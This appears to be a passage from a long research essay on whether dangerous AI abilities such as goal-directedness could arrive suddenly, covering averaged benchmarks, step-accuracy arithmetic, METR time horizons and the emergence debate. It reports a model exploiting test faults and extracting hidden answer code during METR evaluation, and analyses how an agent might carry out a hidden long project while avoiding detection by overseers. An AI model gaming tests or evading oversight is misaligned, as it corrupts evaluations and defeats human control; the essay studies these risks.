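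Each of these curves follows a fixed model over the hours of a single run, so they show how averaging hides jumps, but not that new models acquire abilities in jumps. *EdgeBench* makes one comparison between models and reports that the speed of learning within a run roughly doubled every three months among models released since September 2025. That figure is an average over 18 tasks, so the individual tasks could have improved steadily or in jumps.

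### Jumps inside a smooth training curve

Training provides a second example. Developers track a model's progress by its loss, the average error in its predictions, which usually falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that this smooth decline hides many separate breakthroughs. They trained a small model of 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, which requires learning to compute each digit of the answer and when to carry a one.

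They first grouped individual predictions whose losses fell at similar times. This separated the digits fairly well but not carrying: even in the best group, only 51 per cent of the predictions involved a carry. They then divided the loss on each prediction into parts, according to the direction in which the model's weights were moving during training. Grouping by these parts produced one group in which 97 per cent of the predictions involved a carry. It also showed breakthroughs after the overall loss had levelled off in 35.5 per cent of the groups, compared with none when the researchers used the undivided loss. Even the loss on a single prediction can therefore hide separate improvements, because it adds these parts together.

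A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results, with groups that matched particular grammatical constructions. Both models are tiny by current standards. The 35.5 per cent may include gradual late improvements as well as sudden ones, because the researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most.

An earlier theory suggested why loss might fall smoothly even if models learn each skill all at once. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn indivisible skills, or quanta, which they either have or lack. In their model, networks learn the most useful skills first, and the k-th skill matters on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1). The avoidable loss that remains after n skills is the sum of the shares for all the missing skills. This sum is roughly proportional to n^−α,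 a smooth power law like those researchers observe in real models.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial test with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to say whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Networks typically learned each subtask suddenly, at its own scale, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was noisier across network sizes, possibly because the random starting point affects which subtasks a network learns. Since the researchers compared networks of different sizes, their results come closer to a trend across models than those in *EdgeBench* do.

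It also shows how a jump can be hidden when tasks have unequal weights. The hundredth most common subtask made up only about 0.05 per cent of the examples, so a network could go from guessing to perfect answers on it with almost no effect on the average. If dangerous conduct is rare in the data behind an aggregate score, a jump in that conduct may move the score by far less than the one point in the earlier example.

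Real language models showed this pattern less clearly. When Michaud and colleagues compared models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens draws on many skills, each of which helps a little. That may be right, but the curves would look the same if much of the learning were gradual.

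Researchers still use the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to study how a model's architecture affects training efficiency. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) repeated the basic result with 64 artificial tasks. Each task showed a sharp drop as it was learned, but the drop in the average was 22.6 times as wide as the median task's. They caution that they haven't tested the idea on large language models, and that complex skills may develop gradually.

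*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises two further problems. Researchers identify the quanta only after the fact, and often can't interpret what they find. The theory also usually treats skills as independent, although some skills build on others. Minniti and colleagues studied a simple case of this, using 32 tasks that each combined a unique component with one shared by all. Once a network learns a shared component, every task that needs it can improve at the same time, and an average over tasks would not hide this joint improvement so easily.

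### If goal-directedness is a general trait

The main objection is that goal-directedness may be more like a single trait that affects everything an agent does than like a hundred separate skills. Models rank similarly across the Blocksworld tasks, which is weak evidence for this. If so, a sudden increase in goal-directedness should raise many scores together, and the average should jump.

The objection holds if the trait itself jumps between one model and the next and the test contains many tasks that depend on it, because the average will then jump too. A smooth average is good evidence that this has not happened. But a general trait can also grow smoothly while different tasks require different amounts of it. In the hundred-task example, a single number, the model's scale, determines every result, yet no two tasks jump at the same scale.

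Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a milder version of this picture in its Capabilities Index. The index gives each model one general score and fits each benchmark with an S-shaped curve that depends on that score. The curves vary from shallow to steep, so a single general ability can still produce separate thresholds for different tasks, some of them steep.

Plenty of evidence supports such a general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind.

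These figures probably overstate how closely abilities move together from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A skill that only one or two models have would also add little to the total variation, so a factor could explain 90 per cent of that variation without reflecting the skill. Even in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, results on a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

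Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis with a general factor that explained 65.6 per cent of the variation and a second factor for knowledge, reading and writing. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the second component seemed to reflect being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps maths. This component was only borderline significant, but it bears on the objection because it suggests that agentic skill may be partly separate from general ability.

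The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Cartography*, in which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared several explanations of the scores and preferred one with a strong general factor plus a smaller factor specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose very consistently with model size, with a reliability of 0.97 (where 1 is perfect). The reliability for raw scores was only 0.53, although the two calculations differ somewhat.

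Once Hardy and colleagues had accounted for general ability, model size made no significant difference to instruction following, but training models to follow instructions made a large and very consistent difference. Several practices associated with better instruction following were also associated with worse results on a test of reasoning about stories, so an average over both tests would partly cancel these changes out. The average was also a poor guide to the general factor among the highest-ranked models. Only one model from the top 1 per cent of the leaderboard stayed in the top 1 per cent on the general factor, though about 90 per cent stayed in the top tenth.

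None of these studies measured goal-directedness, and most of the benchmarks in *AI Cartography* consist of questions rather than long tasks. Of the abilities that Hardy and colleagues separated, instruction following is the closest to working towards the goal in a prompt, and it depended much more on training choices than on model size. This is some reason to doubt that goal-directedness simply rises and falls with general ability.

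The implications for risk depend on the kind of ability the dangerous task requires. If it requires mainly a general trait, the task has a threshold somewhere on the average score. People could look for that threshold by testing models on similar but slightly easier tasks, but they could not find it from the average alone. If the task requires a more specific ability, a change in training could produce that ability at almost any average score, so two models with the same average could differ in whether they can do the task.

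## How small gains per step become large gains in task length

A task can have a steep threshold even if the ability behind it improves smoothly. This happens when the task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result, as may be the case in a long calculation or a plan that has to stay hidden. In Blocksworld, by contrast, a careless measurement only makes the model's tower a little shorter.

Let p be the agent's step accuracy, the probability that it carries out one step correctly. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that a mistake at one step makes later mistakes no more or less likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It then gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through n steps with probability

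success on n steps = pⁿ

To find the length of task at which the agent succeeds with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, the 50 per cent horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon (steps) | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
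|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.9 points to a per-step score, but the chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from almost zero to more than one in three. Someone who follows only the per-step score would think progress was slowing, because the earlier rise from 90 to 99 per cent added ten times as many points.

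Success on a 1,000-step task rises from 10 to 90 per cent as step accuracy increases from 99.77 to 99.99 per cent. On a 10-step task, step accuracy has to increase from 79 to 99 per cent to produce the same rise. Long tasks therefore have the kind of threshold the argument about goal-directedness needs, and the longer the task, the narrower the range of step accuracy over which success rises sharply. The same arithmetic can make exact-match scores jump because of how answers are marked, but a failed 1,000-step project is a real failure.

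Success rises much more gradually from one model to the next. To go from 10 to 90 per cent success, an agent has to cut its error rate per step by a factor of about 22, whatever the length of the task. If each new model halves the error rate, this takes four or five models, and a developer who tested each of them on the long task would see success rise in stages.

### Testing the formula with a running sum

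*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can seem to stall on tests of short tasks while the length of task that models can manage keeps growing. Each doubling of the 50 per cent horizon, from one step up to 32, requires a smaller gain in step accuracy, which rises from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98.

They then tested the assumptions. To measure how reliably a model carries out a plan, separately from whether it can make one, they gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

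The researchers tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three of Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the chance that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50 per cent. A model that was 99 per cent accurate at every step would have taken 69 turns to fall below that level. Larger models stayed above it for many more turns than smaller ones that had done just as well on the first turn. The gains from size did not appear to diminish, although four sizes are too few to establish a law.

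The models' step accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers gave credit for adding the right number even when the previous total was wrong, so carrying forward an old mistake could not by itself explain the decline. It could have come from the length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, as it did for the smaller models.

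Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect that models trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled record with more errors. Whatever the cause, self-conditioning breaks two of the formula's assumptions, because accuracy changes over the task and one mistake makes others more likely. A forecast based on first-step accuracy would be too optimistic.

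The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering. They did just as well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that training models to reason this way rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, or that each turn starts fresh because the model no longer sees its earlier reasoning. Asking models to check their previous answers worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of space for text sooner, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

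Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers measured how many words' values each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not manage more than six. Among models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula holds here, those lengths correspond to step accuracies of 99.81, 99.95 and 99.99 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would then differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy, although GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long.

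Adding numbers from a list is a very simple task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on four other artificial tasks. Success declined roughly as pⁿ in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, it held up until a certain length and then collapsed. Accuracy again fell within a run, from 58 per cent of steps in the first third to 44 per cent in the last.

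In the most agent-like of these tasks, a model had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links and succeeded 87 per cent of the time with eight. Since 0.87 squared is 0.76, the formula predicts 76 per cent with sixteen links, but the actual figure was 13 per cent. The formula correctly predicts that success falls as the chain gets longer, but extrapolating from shorter tasks can give very inaccurate estimates.

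### What recovery does to the curve

An agent that writes software can run its code, read the error message and try again, so the assumption that it never repairs a mistake is often too pessimistic. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, but notices and repairs 90 per cent of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then leaves lasting damage, and the 50 per cent horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. If the agent repairs 99 per cent of its mistakes, the horizon is about 6,900 steps. (This ignores the extra steps that repairs take.)

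Recovery can therefore sharply raise an agent's success on long tasks without changing its per-step score. If researchers record only whether the agent gets each step right at the first attempt, its score stays at 99 per cent in all three cases. Its success rate on a 1,000-step task, however, rises from 0.004 per cent to 37 per cent and then to 90 per cent.

Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error, but recovery seems to have improved over the years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

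### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Kwa and colleagues, who work with the evaluation organisation METR, measure a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on every task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

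METR would not count the running sum as a long task, however many numbers it contained. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Longer tasks may therefore also be harder, so a rising time horizon does not by itself show that step accuracy has improved.

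METR's estimates of the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

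The most recent of these estimates are very uncertain. To locate a horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Lee reports that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated". Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

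Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating runs and whether it counted them.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relying partly on the news site The Information, that METR has added much longer tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon reportedly doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand,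 but they suggest that the earlier growth has continued.

Horizons on other work can be far shorter, so a horizon measured on one kind of task is a poor guide to when an agent will manage another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code to run and serve models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He finds that extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons more than 30 times too long for this work.

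### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that METR's results follow a version of pⁿ in continuous time. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance:

success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

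Here T is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the model, the 80 per cent horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth of it. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

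This lets us calculate how long a steep rise in success would take. An agent with a half-life of 8 hours has a 3 per cent chance of completing a project that would take a person 40 hours. After one doubling of the half-life, its chance is 18 per cent, after two it is 42 per cent, and after three it is 65 per cent. If the half-life doubles every four months, the success rate on this project rises from 3 to 65 per cent in a year, even though the doubling time stays constant.

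People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but he also pointed out that mixing people of different abilities would slow the decline.

By February 2026 he had changed his mind about AI agents too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his new conclusion that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Fergus Hamilton did a similar analysis using Weibull curves, in which the probability of success is exp(−(t/b)^κ) and b sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans.

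With κ at 0.7, an agent would complete a task five times as long as its 50 per cent horizon about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in Ord's original model. But its 99 per cent horizon would be roughly a four-hundredth of its 50 per cent horizon, instead of a seventieth. Such an agent would be more likely than Ord's model predicts to complete a very long project occasionally, but less dependable on short ones.

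OpenAI's success rates also fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would suggest. Under a constant hazard, a 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours would imply 21 per cent (0.46 squared) on tasks twice as long. OpenAI reports 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

### What repeated runs can show

A slow decline in success on longer tasks does not prove that agents become steadier as they work. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The agent's average success is 38 per cent on four-hour tasks and 25 per cent on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 15 per cent. The hazard seems to fall with length, even though it is constant within each task, because nearly all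 the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that METR's time-horizon curves, however accurately researchers measure them, cannot rule out that agents become more likely to fail as they go on. These curves have the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets the steepness. If β is less than 1, the same curve can result from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided that tasks differ from one another in the right way. If β is greater than 1, a rising hazard is still possible.

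Running the agent twice on each task can show whether it is unreliable on all of them or reliable on only some, which the single-run success rate cannot show. Suppose it succeeds in half of its runs on three-hour tasks. If every run has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, both runs on a task will succeed 25 per cent of the time. If the agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the other half, both runs will succeed 50 per cent of the time.

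METR's results lie between these extremes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, never on another third and sometimes on the rest. If it had an even chance on that last third, two runs would both succeed on about 42 per cent of the tasks. The distinction matters for risk because an agent may get several attempts. If it has an even chance at a task, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but extra attempts don't help with a task it can never do.

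Zhao uses the same idea to test whether the hazard changes within a task. If it is constant, two successful runs of a four-hour task are as likely as one successful run of an equally difficult eight-hour task, since both require eight hours without a failure. In the example of easy and hard tasks, two four-hour runs both succeed 25 per cent of the time, as does a single eight-hour run. If the hazard fell as the agent worked, the long run would succeed more often than the pair of short ones because its second half would be safer than its first, and if the hazard rose, the long run would succeed less often.

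The comparison works only under several assumptions, which METR's data cannot confirm. Two runs of the same task must be independent, so a temporary fault that affects both would distort the result. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and Zhao's estimates also require the success curve to have METR's shape. An eight-hour task must behave like a four-hour task that continues for another four hours.

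Under these assumptions, Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence points to a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the leading models showed a clear rise.

A rising hazard could mean that mistakes make further mistakes more likely, as in the running-sum experiment. But it could also mean that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with a much simpler task.

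### How foreseeable the rise is

Smooth improvement in accuracy on each step can make success on long tasks rise steeply, even without a sudden change inside the model. This part of the threshold argument is sound. The departures from the formula change where the rise occurs and how steep it is, but they don't remove it.

This effect is weaker support for the idea that danger will arrive without warning. If an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right and a task has 1,000 steps, anyone who knows both figures can calculate in advance that cutting errors tenfold will raise success to about 37 per cent. Testing the agent on 100-step tasks can also give warning, provided that they resemble the longer one, because the agent will already succeed on about 37 per cent of them while its success on 1,000 steps is still negligible.

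It is difficult, though, to measure step accuracy precisely enough to predict success on long tasks. Suppose researchers observe 3,000 steps and find three mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 per cent, so the agent's chance of completing 1,000 steps could be anywhere from about 5 to 81 per cent.

The steps in a dangerous task are harder to count than those in an arithmetic sum. Nobody reliably knows how many steps a hidden project lasting months would take, or how many mistakes it could contain and still succeed. Oversight also adds a risk of failure that better execution may not reduce. If overseers had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of catching the agent at each step, even an agent that never made a mistake would complete 1,000 steps undetected only 0.7 per cent of the time. An agent would have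 to get better at avoiding detection as well as make fewer mistakes.

No one has tested whether the formula applies to goal-directedness. Using it would make sense if an agent had some chance of losing its goal at each step and rarely returned to it. But the score from Everitt and colleagues is a share of the possible gain over chance, so a score of 0.99 does not mean that the agent keeps to its goal on 99 steps out of 100. To test the formula, researchers would need to record how often agents abandon a goal during long tasks and how often they return to it.

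## Whether sudden gains are real or made by the metric

A sudden rise in an agent's success on long projects is real, but a sudden rise in a model's test score may come from how the test is scored. Researchers have argued about this since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to such abilities. The dispute is about arithmetic and exam questions, but it helps to show when a steep curve reflects a real gain.

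### The case for a metric artefact

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the observation that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as models get larger. For illustration, they suppose that the loss on each token follows a power law:

loss = (N / c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If each digit of an answer is one token and only an exact match counts, the probabilities for the digits multiply to give the expected score, just as the probabilities of success at each step multiply in a long task.

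Take five models of increasing size, with invented accuracies, working on sums with five-digit answers:

| Digits right | Wrong digits per answer | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers seems to rise sharply after the third model. A small test makes the rise look more sudden. With 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would score zero about a third of the time, so both could appear to lack the ability even though the second is better.

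Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. A model usually gets credit for a question if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises this probability from 49 to 51 per cent goes from no credit to full credit, while its Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24. The score on a whole test would jump only if models crossed 50 per cent on many questions at about the same model size, which they may not do.

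Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which was then available in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or change to reach the right answer, the improvement looked smooth. After adding more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

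The researchers next looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that supplied much of the evidence for emergent abilities. If sudden gains came from the models, they should show up under most reasonable metrics. But more than 92 per cent of the results labelled by hand as emergent used either exact matching or the usual multiple-choice score. Google's LaMDA models showed sudden gains on some of the multiple-choice tasks, and these gains disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score.

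They also produced a sudden gain on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off they picked, the larger networks seemed to have suddenly gained a new ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that large models may still have real emergent abilities. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) was less careful and put their finding under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

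### How strong the case is

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find the case that the metric creates sudden gains weaker than it looks. They point out that GPT-3's exact-match accuracy on some answers rose from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between neighbouring model sizes, and that a logarithmic scale only makes the rise look gentler. But those sizes were 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, and with no model in between, the data cannot show how abrupt the rise was.

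A sudden rise in accuracy can be compatible with steady improvement per digit. Berti and colleagues cite results from Ganguli and colleagues on adding three-digit numbers, where accuracy was 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. If the answers had four digits and errors were independent, the models would have got 32, 53 and 95 per cent of the digits right. That looks like fairly steady progress, given how much larger the third model was.

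Berti and colleagues also object that the statistical test Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for sudden gains is too strict. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get an "emergence score" of 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100. This is a fair complaint, but the hand-labelled results didn't depend on the cut-off and supported the same conclusion.

Some jumps remain even when models get partial credit, and these are harder for Schaeffer and colleagues to explain. Wei and colleagues found such jumps in modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements, phonetic transcription and French-to-English translation. The translation example may be weaker than the others. Other evidence for that jump used BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit by comparing runs of up to four words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can still rise sharply when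 errors per token fall only slightly.

### Tipping points under graded metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They found that models with the same training loss did about equally well on twelve sets of English and Chinese questions, whatever their size.

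On eight of the twelve test sets, results improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. When the researchers rescored the two exam sets with graded metrics, the probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat until about the same loss, then rose.

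The Brier score improved before that point too, but Du and colleagues warn that this doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options. If it puts all its confidence in one option at random, its squared errors over the four options add up to 1.5 on average. If it spreads its confidence evenly, they add up to 0.75, so the model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less sure of its guesses.

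The tipping point on the exams therefore doesn't seem to come from pass-or-fail marking. This is less clear for the word problems, because the researchers did not rescore them. Either way, the results climbed gradually after the tipping point, so Du and colleagues found where improvement begins rather than a sudden leap to competence. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would still have predicted no improvement.

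Berti and colleagues describe a sharper example from Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues also found a sharp transition with model size. Both transitions remained when they measured loss, a graded metric. They attribute this to a model's limited capacity, which it divides among the different kinds of data, so rare facts may get none until the model is large enough or the facts are common enough.

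Averaging can also create a sudden rise. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on the hard questions first got worse and then better, while results on the easy ones got better, then worse, then steadily better. At first these changes cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat even though results on both groups were changing. The score began to rise sharply when results on the easy questions started improving again.

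### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most of these comparisons use one trained model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds at each size. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. In one task, networks trained to add numbers had to add longer ones than they had seen in training.

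At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the task and a group that mostly couldn't. On a similar counting task, with the same data and settings, performance jumped suddenly as the network grew for one seed and rose in a nearly straight line for another.

The share of addition runs that succeeded mostly changed gradually with network size. The main exception was at the smallest sizes, where two-layer networks could not learn the task but some three-layer networks could. That threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

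Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four successive model sizes. The average success rate over many runs rises in a straight line, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees only one success or failure per size. There is a 54 per cent chance that these results will show a single jump, with all the smaller models failing and all the larger ones succeeding. The first success may come at the second, third or fourth size. The jump marks a real difference between two models, but the larger size only made that difference more likely.

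Zhao and colleagues checked whether pass-or-fail scoring had created the two groups. They rescored the networks by the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the groups remained. This test only partly answers Schaeffer and colleagues, because one bad token can still give an otherwise good answer a bad score.

Their experiment with real language models also used ordinary loss. They took two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10 per cent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them scored around the level of guessing or higher. The split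 at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss (p < 0.001). The larger model's runs did not split on the same mixture.

The split is real, but it may be weak evidence about difficult skills. Runs in the lower group failed because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. The upper group starts at 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether the model had relearned how to answer this kind of question. Format may also explain part of the tipping point that Du and colleagues found on the exams, although scores on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with similar prompts, improved from the start.

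If more serious abilities behave in the same way, a test showing that one model lacks a dangerous ability would be less reassuring than it seems. The developer might train another model with the same recipe and get one that has the ability.

### No jump across thousands of models

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores followed continuous curves that sometimes rose and fell in waves. Further gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

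Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) describe a similar analysis of the 1,186 models in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*. They fitted a smooth curve to the relationship between model size and score, allowing for differences between architectures. A smooth curve can change slope but can't jump, so this method would have made a sharp transition hard to see.

Averaging over model families also smooths out jumps, just as averaging over tasks does. If an ability appears suddenly in each family but at different model sizes, because developers trained the families on different data, the average over dozens of families will look smooth. Each benchmark score is also an average over many questions, which has the same effect.

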